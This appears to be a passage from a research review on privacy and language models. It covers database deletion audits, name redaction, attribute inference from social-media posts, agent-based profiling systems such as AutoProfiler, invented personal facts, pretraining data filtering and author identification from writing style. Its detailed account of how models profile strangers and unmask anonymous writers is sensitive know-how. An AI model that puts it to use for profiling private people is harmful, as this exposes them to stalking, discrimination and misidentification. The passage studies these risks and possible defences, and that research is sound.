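With a database, developers can remove a fact about someone without retraining the model. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether such deletions work. They asked Zhao and colleagues' model about each fact with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. In the last case, a correct answer has to come from the model's weights.

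Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights about 13 times (0.11%). With the database on, it gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases for Zhao and colleagues' original database, and in 3.7% to 13.6% of cases for small databases that Raeesi and Roed built to make deletion harder. The rate was highest where other entries pointed to the same answer. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model found "Washington, D.C." in an entry for the seat of government.

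The same could happen with a private person. Deleting the entry that records Dorota's employer would not help much if the hospital's entry still listed her among its physiotherapists. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how completely the system forgets a fact depends mostly on whoever maintains the database. They also suggest deleting entries that closely resemble the target, though this would presumably remove some facts nobody had asked to delete.

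Much of the gap between the 0.11% and the 38.5% of statements that the same model could complete without its database may come from how each group switched the database off. Raeesi and Roed's settings made the model more likely to write a lookup, which returned "unknown", and the model rarely went on to give the right answer. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from starting a lookup, so it had to continue in ordinary text, and it completed 27.4% of the T-REx statements. Someone who had downloaded the weights could do the same. The audit's figure is therefore good evidence of how the system behaves in normal use, but it probably understates what the weights contain. It also comes from a single small model, and most of the databases held only 100 to 240 facts each.

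A more basic limitation for profiling is that this design moves personal information into a database instead of removing it. A database with millions of entries about named people is itself useful to anyone who wants to profile them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or delete entries, but it loses that control if it releases the database with an open-weight model. The design would protect private people best if the developer also kept them out of the database, which brings back the problem of deciding who counts as private.

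### Names as labels and names as knowledge

Names in a text distinguish one person from another and let readers draw on what they already know about each person. Removing names from a document can disrupt both functions, but only the second depends on what a model learned in pretraining. Studies that redact text help separate the two, since many of the losses they report come from difficulty telling people apart.

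Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on text in which generic markers replaced names, places, dates and other details. BART's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive stayed at 93.7%, and its accuracy at judging whether one sentence followed from another fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. But its F1 score for finding answers in a passage fell from 74.9% to 57.7%. Every person in a passage had the same marker, so a sentence about one councillor defeating another would no longer identify the winner.

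The researchers also gave redacted questions to larger models that had been trained normally. The scores below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024. For the last column, the researchers redacted only the details that each task did not depend on.

| Task | Original | Everything redacted | Key details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps of objects among seven people | 100% | 4.8% | 93% |
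| School mathematics problems | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% |
| Working out dates | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% |

The key details for the swaps were the people's names, but the model needed them only to tell the seven people apart, so invented names would have worked as well. In the mathematics problems, the model recovered most of its accuracy with the names still redacted, because the loss had come mainly from removing other details, such as dates and times.

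Numbered placeholders preserve these distinctions. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) used them to mask the questions in eleven benchmarks and tested five models that are now fairly old. On a set of reasoning puzzles averaging 67 mentions of named things each, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with either the real names or numbered placeholders, but only 0.52 when the same generic marker replaced every name.

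The same model's scores fell further on tests of specialist knowledge, from 0.88 to 0.83 on medical questions and from 0.63 to 0.55 on a mixture of academic and professional ones. The researchers' examples suggest that some of this loss was unrelated to removing information about people. In a question about solar eclipses, their tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations, and the model chose the wrong answer. In another question, the tool hid the exchange rates that the model needed to compare. Inaccurate or overly broad detection causes errors like these, and a filter that recognised only people would avoid most of them.

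The largest loss was on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32. This seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues, whose models read masked documents better than standard models did. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cohen and colleagues' models had trained on placeholders from the start, while GPT-4o mini was first given them in the test. A developer who masks names in pretraining would normally let users type real names, a third situation, which researchers have barely tested.

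Masking names sometimes improved scores. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models scored higher without the names, and Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suspect that a familiar name can prompt a model to recall a false association. If so, a model that loses names also loses some misinformation about the people who bear them.

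A model needs stored knowledge of named people to answer biographical questions without documents, check a claim about someone from memory, or recognise whom an unnamed description fits. Without that knowledge, it can still read a passage, follow an argument or keep track of several people, as long as it can tell them apart. It seldom needs names to judge the tone of a review or how everyday objects behave. Removing names therefore mainly affects recall, one of the three routes to a profile. The reading skills that the other two, inference and search, rely on would probably remain.

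Most of the knowledge that users would miss concerns public figures, whose biographies developers already try to keep. A filter that masked only private people's names would remove far fewer of the facts that users ask about, so the model should lose much less than Cohen and colleagues' closed-book scores suggest. The main loss would come from mistakes, such as masking the name of a scientist or a brand of microwave.

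## How well do models infer personal facts from text they are given?

Language models can often work out a writer's age, sex or home city from posts that don't state them. In most tests, leading models get between 70% and 95% of such facts right. These scores probably overstate what a model could learn about a typical person, because researchers tend to choose people who post a lot and facts that a human reader can also find. Models also make things up about people, much more often when they describe someone freely than when they list inferences with evidence.

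### From a hook turn to Melbourne

The commuter's complaint about a hook turn comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed study of attribute inference by language models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly inferred from the complaint that the writer was from Melbourne.

To reach that answer, the model has to connect a clue in the text with a general fact about the world. The researchers wrote other examples to resemble real comments, and they work in the same way:

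| What the writer mentions | General fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a junction for a hook turn | Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne | Lives in Melbourne |
| Watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade | Children in first grade are about six | Aged about 60 in 2023 |
| Having to do "RS" in Switzerland before university | RS is recruit school, which is compulsory only for men | Male |
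| Growing up near ruins, half of which are in the British Museum | The museum holds many of the Parthenon's sculptures | From Athens |

A single clue usually leaves many candidates, such as everyone in Melbourne, but combining clues reduces the number. The researchers' illustration ends with a profile of a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. Her age and sex must have come from other remarks, since a hook turn indicates neither. Marshwren's posts could be combined in the same way. Her account of the flood might narrow her home to a few villages, and her weekend shifts might suggest a hospital job.

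### The first large test

To measure how often such inferences succeed, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. Reddit doesn't publish its users' personal details, so the researchers read the profiles themselves and labelled whichever of eight attributes they could work out. They rated each label for certainty and difficulty, and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute.

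GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, got 51% right with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 |
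| Age, within five years | 78.3% | 120 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 |
| Education | 67.8% | 115 |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 |

The overall score depends on the mix of attributes. Sex and relationship status, which have few possible answers, supplied 42% of the labels. Without those two attributes, GPT-4's score would have been 78%. The location result is more impressive, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from.

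The models might have seen these old comments in pretraining, so the researchers also tested whether the models could complete 720 of the longer ones from memory. Among the models the researchers could check, the only close matches were text that is common on the web, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. GPT-4 was therefore probably inferring the answers rather than remembering the comments.

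People took about 112 hours to label the profiles, and Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds for a profile that took a person a few minutes, so much of the speedup came from processing many profiles at once. This would matter little to someone pursuing Dorota Pell alone, but it could matter a lot to a government or a fraud ring sifting thousands of accounts.

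### What remains after anonymization

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft. It replaced names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks, even when its confidence in a match was low. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, although the tool was meant to remove every place name.

The tool worked best on facts that people found easy to spot. For the 187 easiest labels it covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. At the middle level of difficulty, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%, because the evidence was often slang or context that the tool wasn't designed to remove. For example, a comment full of Singaporean English still points to Singapore without any place names. Accuracy on the hardest labels fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were only 13 of these, so the drop amounts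 to one answer.

This experiment cleaned the text the model was given to read, not its training data. It shows that removing names and numbers from someone's posts leaves much of the evidence in place. It did not test whether a model would be worse at using that evidence if its training data had contained less personal information.

### AutoProfiler

A single request works well for a short profile, but some people have written thousands of posts, most of them irrelevant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system called AutoProfiler to handle such histories. The paper later appeared in the findings of a leading 2026 conference on language technology. AutoProfiler divides the work among four agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions:

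- The strategist decides what to do next.
- The retriever collects posts in batches of ten.
- The extractor infers facts from them, recording the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for each.
- The summarizer merges the new facts into the profile and resolves contradictions.

The researchers checked its accuracy in three ways that measure different things. They first ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 facts per person, including health conditions and family troubles. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 1,000 facts. Of these, 98% had a confidence score of 4 or 5, and the two researchers agreed with all of those. But because they didn't know who the users were, they could judge only whether the facts looked right and couldn't confirm that they were true.

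Their second check used 220 Twitter accounts belonging to verified public figures, academics and doctoral students. After masking names and places in the tweets, the researchers checked the models' inferences about academics and students against their web pages. They had GPT-4 judge the inferences about public figures from its own knowledge. Depending on the model and the group, 82% to 91% of the inferences were right. GPT-5 was the most accurate and Llama 3 the least.

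In the third, the researchers gave GPT-4 the finished profiles of the public figures and asked it to name them. It named 85% to 92% of them from profiles built with five older models, and 95% from profiles built with GPT-5. These percentages measure how often GPT-4 identified the person, not how accurate the individual facts were, and they depend on GPT-4 having already learned a great deal about famous people. They are therefore poor evidence of how easily someone could name a private person such as marshwren.

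Splitting the work among four agents seemed to help. With GPT-4, their profiles led to the right name 92% of the time, compared with 72% for profiles from the extractor alone. The full system took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per person, while the researchers estimate that a human profiler would need about an hour.

### Later models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2023 study. OpenAI has gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and then GPT-6 Astra, Google has replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, and Anthropic and Meta have released several generations of Claude and Llama. Size remains a useful guide to how well models infer attributes within a family, but not between families. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters inferred attributes better than Qwen3 with 14 billion.

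Staab and colleagues didn't release their Reddit profiles, so much of the later research uses the artificial dataset SynthPAI. According to *SPARC* (2026), language models playing invented people wrote its more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments. Three groups have tested similar models on it and reported quite different results. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, compared AutoProfiler with the single-prompt method from the 2023 study. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, used the single prompt to measure accuracy before applying a defence. In the table, the figures from Du and colleagues are simple averages over the eight attributes.

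| Study | Model | Single prompt | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | 77.9% | 87.0% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-5 | 80.3% | 89.7% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.6% | – |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | – |

The same model, given the same kind of prompt, scored 70.6% in one study and 88.7% in another. This gap is much larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Differences in scoring probably explain part of it. For example, Khan and colleagues accept the right country when the true answer is a city. They also used a filtered set of 700 facts. It therefore makes little sense to compare scores from different studies, or to treat a difference of a few points as progress.

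The table also casts doubt on whether AutoProfiler needs to be so complex. AutoProfiler beat the single prompt by about nine points in Du and colleagues' tests, but Khan and colleagues found no advantage. SynthPAI's histories average only 26 comments, so a model can easily read one in a single pass.

Khan and colleagues also tested the methods on real Reddit users, whose ages and sexes they took from flair, a tag that users display beside their names. They removed comments that directly stated age or sex, which left 93,591 comments by 208 people. The single prompt scored 92.1%. AutoProfiler scored 57.0%, mainly because it failed to finish for 64 people with long histories, although it was meant for such people. Among the 143 people whom every method could handle, the single prompt scored 94.8% and AutoProfiler scored 82.2%.

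Their own system, GraphProfiler, was slightly less accurate on SynthPAI but traced each conclusion to particular posts. On the real accounts, it typically cited only about 3% of a person's posts. In a test on 30 people whose age or sex it had inferred correctly, it was still right 73.3% of the time after the researchers deleted every post it had cited, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of random posts. Marshwren could therefore delete her most revealing posts and still leave enough hints in the others for a model to profile her.

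### Photographs, phones and changing interests

Models can also draw on clues other than text. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 people in the United States to install an app that collected their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. Open-weight Llama models then made five inferences about each person, and each person rated how accurate theirs were.

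Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences fully accurate, 16.7% partly accurate, 13.1% somewhat wrong and 17.8% badly wrong. They rated the few others neutral.

These scores are much lower than those from Reddit, but the task was harder and the models were far from the best available. The models chose their own topics, including illnesses, debts and religion, instead of filling in eight standard attributes. The people rating the answers knew the truth, which makes this one of the more trustworthy measurements.

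Photos contributed to fewer inferences than any other kind of data. The models' explanations mentioned them 15.1% of the time, compared with 36.3% for location. The most useful images were often screenshots, such as one of a betting app, rather than photographs of places or people. Of the inferences that drew on screenshots, 52.9% were accurate. The study doesn't show how well a model can tell where a photograph was taken from the scenery alone, because the models also had the phone's location.

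Facts about people also change. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on posts by more than 7,000 users of five Chinese platforms. The models had to choose which topics a person would post about next from a list in which a quarter of the options were right. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.3% of the right topics, GPT-5.1 found 38.9%, and random guessing found 23.7%. Models often chose interests the person had already dropped. The benchmark tests predictions of interests rather than inferences about age or location, but it suggests that a profile built from old posts may be out of date without the model detecting it.

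### Why the scores look so high

Most of these studies chose people about whom there was a lot to find. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 Reddit forums likely to contain personal details. Even so, their 1,066 labels cover only 26% of the possible combinations of person and attribute. GPT-4 got about 911 of them right, or fewer than two confirmed facts per person. It may have guessed other facts correctly, but nobody could check them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that AutoProfiler works less well on people who post little, as most internet users do.

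The labels can also be wrong when people guess them from the same posts that the model reads. If a teenager pretends to be a married engineer, the researcher and the model may both conclude that the writer is one, and the test will count the model's wrong answer as correct. When two of Staab and colleagues' labellers independently examined the same 246 attributes, they agreed on 222. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, so some of its apparent errors on other attributes may have been due to wrong labels.

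People who label texts can also miss facts that only a model would infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short SynthPAI texts to 240 US adults and asked which attributes a model could infer from each. The participants' answers were only slightly better than chance. Researchers who label datasets have more practice than these participants, but the result suggests that many people would not recognise what their own posts reveal.

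SynthPAI avoids guessed labels because each author's attributes were set before the comments were written. But a language model prompted to write as a nurse from Leeds may include more obvious hints than a real nurse would. The flair test is more convincing here because real users supplied the labels and wrote the comments.

Some attributes are also easy to guess with no evidence at all. If 70% of a forum's users are men, always answering "male" scores 70%. A fairer measure is how far a model closes the gap between guessing and perfection:

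improvement over guessing = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (100% − accuracy of guessing)

Staab and colleagues ran a simulation in which a chatbot tried to learn about its users through friendly conversation, with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot inferred sex correctly 67.9% of the time and location 60.3% of the time. If half the invented users were women, guessing would have been right about sex 50% of the time, so the chatbot did only 36% better than guessing. Its result on location was more impressive, because a guess would almost always be wrong.

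The main results are better than guessing would produce. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that always answering with a typical age would be within five years for 24.0% of SynthPAI's authors, while GPT-4 with the single prompt scored 69.4%. In a separate test, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tweets of 1,900 people, drawn from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women. It identified the person's sex correctly in 90.2% of cases, compared with 82.2% for the best specialised system in an earlier competition on similar data.

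### Invented facts

Tests of attribute inference usually cover facts that the text is known to reveal. But a model may also answer when it has too little evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often this happens. They created 150 fictional people and gave 12 models only three facts about each, such as a job, a hobby and a recent mishap with a cat. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home.

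A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified the 143,616 resulting claims by whether the three facts supported them. It counted reasonable one-step inferences as supported, but not stereotypes or inventions. A human reader agreed with its classification on 95% of 400 sampled claims. The unsupported share was between 35% and 49% for every model, and 38.5% for GPT-5.5. By task, it ranged from 27.0% when models chose a present to 57.8% when they described a home. These are not error rates, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

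When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer and give evidence for each item, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to matter. An investigator who asks for evidence could get a fairly reliable list, while someone who asks for a vivid portrait of marshwren could get inference mixed with fiction.

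Models do not reliably identify which of their own claims are unsupported. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to check their own work, Qwen3 8B, which made the most unsupported claims, flagged 13.0% of its claims, while the judge rejected 48.7%. Most models were better at identifying which of their answers contained the most unsupported content, so self-checking has some value for comparing answers from the same model.

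Invented details may also accumulate when a system keeps adding to a profile. In a small trial with two fictional people, the average number of inferences GPT-5.5 stored grew from 18.5 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. It kept the phrase "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to retain earlier inferences, which partly explains the growth. AutoProfiler has an agent that removes such contradictions, and its accuracy fell only slightly when Du and colleagues replaced 10% of each person's comments with other people's.

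### How a wrong profile does harm

Even a model that is usually right about each attribute will often get something wrong in a full profile. If each of eight attributes had an independent 85.5% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct only 29% of the time. The accurate parts also make the rest more believable. Someone who sees that a profile is right about marshwren's divorce and shift work has little reason to doubt the village it names.

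The errors in Radway and colleagues' study show that wrong inferences can be plausible. A third were wrong assumptions about income, often based on the person's neighbourhood. About 12% were true of someone else. For example, one model inferred from photos that a participant owned or rode a horse, but the photos showed the participant's daughter.

Low accuracy is only partial protection. It makes the intended target harder to find, but it can also put people at risk who have posted nothing. One participant whose income the model had overestimated worried about what the tax authorities or "some home invader" would make of it. An employer might reject someone over an illness they don't have. A government looking for an anonymous critic might identify the wrong person, such as another physiotherapist in the same town, who would then have to prove that she never wrote the posts.

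## Would filtering weaken inference as well?

Filtering out personal information would probably do little to stop a model from inferring a stranger's age, sex or home city from their posts, but it could do much more to stop it from recognising who wrote them. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because nobody appears to have trained matched models with and without personal information and compared how well they infer facts about people.

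Such an experiment looks feasible. In Staab and colleagues' tests, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters inferred about half of the labelled attributes correctly, so models of that size could show whether filtering lowers the score. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models of almost the same size to test a different kind of filter. A profiling experiment would train one model on ordinary web text, another on the same text with personal details masked, and a third on text without any biographical prose about private people. All three would then infer attributes from the same strangers' posts.

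The nearest existing experiments fine-tuned models that had already been pretrained on unfiltered text. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024) trained classifiers for sensitive tasks on original text and on pseudonymized versions of it. In English, almost half of the classifiers trained on pseudonymized text did better than their counterparts trained on the original. In French, the classifier trained on the original text did better in almost every case. Pseudonyms therefore had no consistent effect, but all the classifiers could still draw on what they had learned in pretraining.

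*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a test on medical records. The researchers replaced patients' direct identifiers with an "X", adapted an older language model called BERT to the records, and checked whether it could predict the identifiers. They also checked whether it could tell which patients smoked or had illnesses linked to obesity, and counted success at this as usefulness. A method that met both goals would hide a patient's name but still let the model infer that the patient smokes, which is the harmful ability when someone is profiling that patient.

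### Removing a whole subject

Filtering can remove an ability that depends on a subject the filter can recognise and cut out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew no medicine but still knew biology and other related subjects. Only larger models have enough dangerous knowledge to test, so the study used medicine as a harmless substitute.

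They labelled individual tokens, not whole documents. Using a tool that splits another model's internal activity into recognisable features, they identified about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used a sample of the labelled text to train a small classifier to mark medical tokens throughout the training set. Such a filter can remove a remark about foodborne illness from an article about growing vegetables without soil and keep the rest.

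Rathi and Radford then trained some models with loss masking on the marked tokens. For others, they also replaced these medical words with a placeholder. They compared both methods with document filtering, which deletes every document that a classifier judges to be medical.

To measure the effect, they calculated how much of the training effort on medicine each filter had wasted:

compute slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

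For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with placeholders and about 30-fold with document filtering. An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power would have predicted medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders. The effect of both kinds of filter grew with model size, starting from the smallest models, which had 61 million parameters.

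The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but the researchers found no loss in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Some of the models' answers to open questions about health were fluent nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result by deleting documents to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance level on questions about this knowledge when they had to rate each possible answer separately, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. The knowledge was also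 hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, pretrained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

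(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model's score could fall by only 8.7 points, so this is a weaker test than the other two. When the researchers added a second classifier, the most accurate one on artificial examples, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. A classifier's accuracy on test examples is therefore an unreliable guide to how filtering with it will affect a model.

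### What a filtered model can do with supplied text

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts from their weights but not their ability to understand text on the same subject.

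This matters for profiling because the profiler supplies the posts. However, the abstracts O'Brien and colleagues used contained the answers, while marshwren does not say in her posts where she lives. The model has to use general knowledge to infer it, so the effect of filtering depends on how much of that knowledge it removes.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents, such as a laboratory technique. They don't expect it to work for broad tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Attribute inference fits neither description neatly. It uses precise facts, such as where drivers make hook turns, but these facts come from millions of ordinary documents on every subject.

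### The knowledge behind an inference

Suppose marshwren's posts contain four remarks, none of which mentions her name, age or village. The table shows what a model would need to know to use each one.

| What marshwren mentions | What the model needs to know | Where it could learn this |
|---|---|---|
| A flood that closed the lower road in the week of the school fair | Which rivers flooded, and when | News reports, official flood records |
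| A shortcut down a "ginnel" | In which parts of England people use this word for an alley | Dictionaries, novels, local forums |
| Watching the 1999 solar eclipse just before she started her GCSE courses | That English pupils start these courses at about 14 | School websites, guides for parents |
| A handover at half past seven every other Saturday | How hospitals organise shifts | Job advertisements, staff handbooks |

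Together, the remarks suggest a hospital worker in her early forties who lives near a particular river in the north of England. Filtering personal information out of the training data would remove almost nothing in the last column. The filter might mask a councillor's name in a flood report or a head teacher's email address on a school website, but the model would still learn about the flood and the school year.

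Tests on invented people support this argument. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of comments attributed to fictional people, about whom no model can have memorized facts. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 inferred these people's attributes about as accurately as it had inferred those of the real Reddit users in Staab and colleagues' study.

This does not show that a model could have learned to make such inferences without reading about other people. GPT-4 trained on a great deal of text about real people's lives, and some of its skill may come from that text.

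A filter strong enough to prevent these inferences would have to remove most of what a model knows about places, dialects, prices, schools and working life. Rathi and Radford could describe medical text well enough for a classifier to find it. Text that helps a model infer things about people is much harder to describe, because almost any fact about everyday life can make a remark revealing. Even for medicine, a small rise in labelling errors made their filter much less effective.

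Cohen and colleagues trained models on text in which a filter had masked place names as well as people's names, so the text would rarely have connected hook turns with Melbourne. This would probably weaken a model's guesses about where someone lives, although nobody has tested it. The model would also lose useful knowledge, and could not tell a tourist much about Melbourne. Its guesses about age might hardly change, since the filter left dates and ages in the text.

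Such a filter would also have to be extremely thorough. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages, and knowledge of places is spread even more widely. A profiler could also make up for missing knowledge by pasting in a guide to regional dialects or a list of floods, as the abstracts did for missing biology. Combining that material with the posts would be harder for the model than finding an answer in an abstract, but it would not need the knowledge in its weights.

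### Signals in ordinary language

Some clues require even less knowledge, because people of different ages, sexes and countries tend to write differently. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) looked for such differences in more than a million Reddit comments by users who had stated their own traits. They used a small language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained logistic regression models and decision trees, both simple and long-established classifiers, to predict a trait from the numbers.

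They report how far each classifier's F1 score, averaged over both possible answers, exceeded the score from always giving the more common answer.

| Trait | Average improvement in F1 |
|---|---|
| Female or male | 0.254 |
| From the United States or elsewhere | 0.248 |
| Under 25 or older | 0.242 |
| Four personality traits | 0.204 to 0.226 |

These improvements are smaller than they look. If a group is evenly split, always giving the same answer produces an average F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin produces about 0.5. Improving on the constant answer by 0.254 would bring the classifier to about 0.59, only modestly better than the coin. The researchers also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before running the full test, so the averages leave out many combinations that would have scored lower. Some of the clues were also explicit, such as users' descriptions of themselves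 as single men.

The study still suggests that ordinary comments about money, politics or food contain weak traces of age, sex and nationality, and a filter for personal information would leave nearly all of these comments in place. An attacker with enough labelled comments could also train a separate classifier to find such traces, whatever the developer had removed from the main model's training data. But the study cannot show that a model trained without personal information would detect the same signals, because the language model that produced the numbers had been trained on Reddit discussions.

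### Recognising a writer from memory

The case for filtering is much stronger when a model names the writer. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off the chatbot's memory, and a friend got the same result for the column on his own computer.

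According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding with a passage from his 2019 book. His result is weaker evidence because the book had been public for years and the model may have memorized it. One of Piper's readers raised a different doubt, that the model's training data may include her earlier attempts at the same guessing game, which would make her name a likely answer whenever someone asks a model to guess an author.

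According to *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a model can name an author correctly either because it has memorized the text along with the author's name or because it has stored a profile of the author's style and can match the text to it. To rule out memorization, researchers need writing that has never been public.

For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had access to 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a machine learning conference in 2020. The models received one review at a time, with no search tool, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 5.4%.

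The researchers also tested stories and Reddit comments that appeared after Fable 5.2's training data ended. For the comments, the model had to give the writer's username. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much the writer had published or how much the model had already learned about them.

| Writer | Fable 5.2 named them correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with no other activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
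| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |
| Fiction authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Fiction authors with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| Conference reviewers whose names the model rated as unfamiliar | 0% |
| Conference reviewers whose names it rated as very familiar | 76% |

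One would expect this pattern if the models rely on information about particular people in their training data, but it could also arise because prolific writers may have more distinctive styles. Desai and colleagues tested for such information more directly. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that user's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The model's weights evidently contain descriptions of how some users write, linked to their usernames.

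Style is only part of what the models use. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 recent research papers, and it named a co-author of 76% of them. They also asked it which two researchers worked on each paper's problem. One of its answers was a co-author for 12% of the papers when it was given only five keywords, and for 53% when it was given the title and abstract. A model can therefore often narrow down the author of a specialised text by knowing who works on what, which is biographical data.

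### What a filter could do about it

To name the author of a new post, a model must have learned to connect a name or username with a way of writing or a set of interests. A filter that masked "marshwren" wherever it appeared would remove the name from that connection, but the model might still learn the style. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch, each on one author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by other authors. A filtered model could similarly learn marshwren's habits from her posts, but it would have no username to give when asked who wrote them.

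Suppose Dorota Pell posts an anonymous review of the hospital, and a manager asks a model who wrote it. The model is very unlikely to answer "Dorota Pell", because she has published almost nothing under her own name. But if she has written hundreds of posts as marshwren, the model might give that username, and the manager could then read about the divorce, the flood and the weekend shifts. Masking usernames in the training data could prevent that answer, while filtering out contact details would not.

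Filtering would help people who post a lot under a pseudonym the most and published authors the least, because developers want to keep authors' names. A columnist who also runs an anonymous account would remain exposed unless the developer removed her signed articles or masked her byline. Neither is likely, since users expect a model to identify the author of a famous essay.

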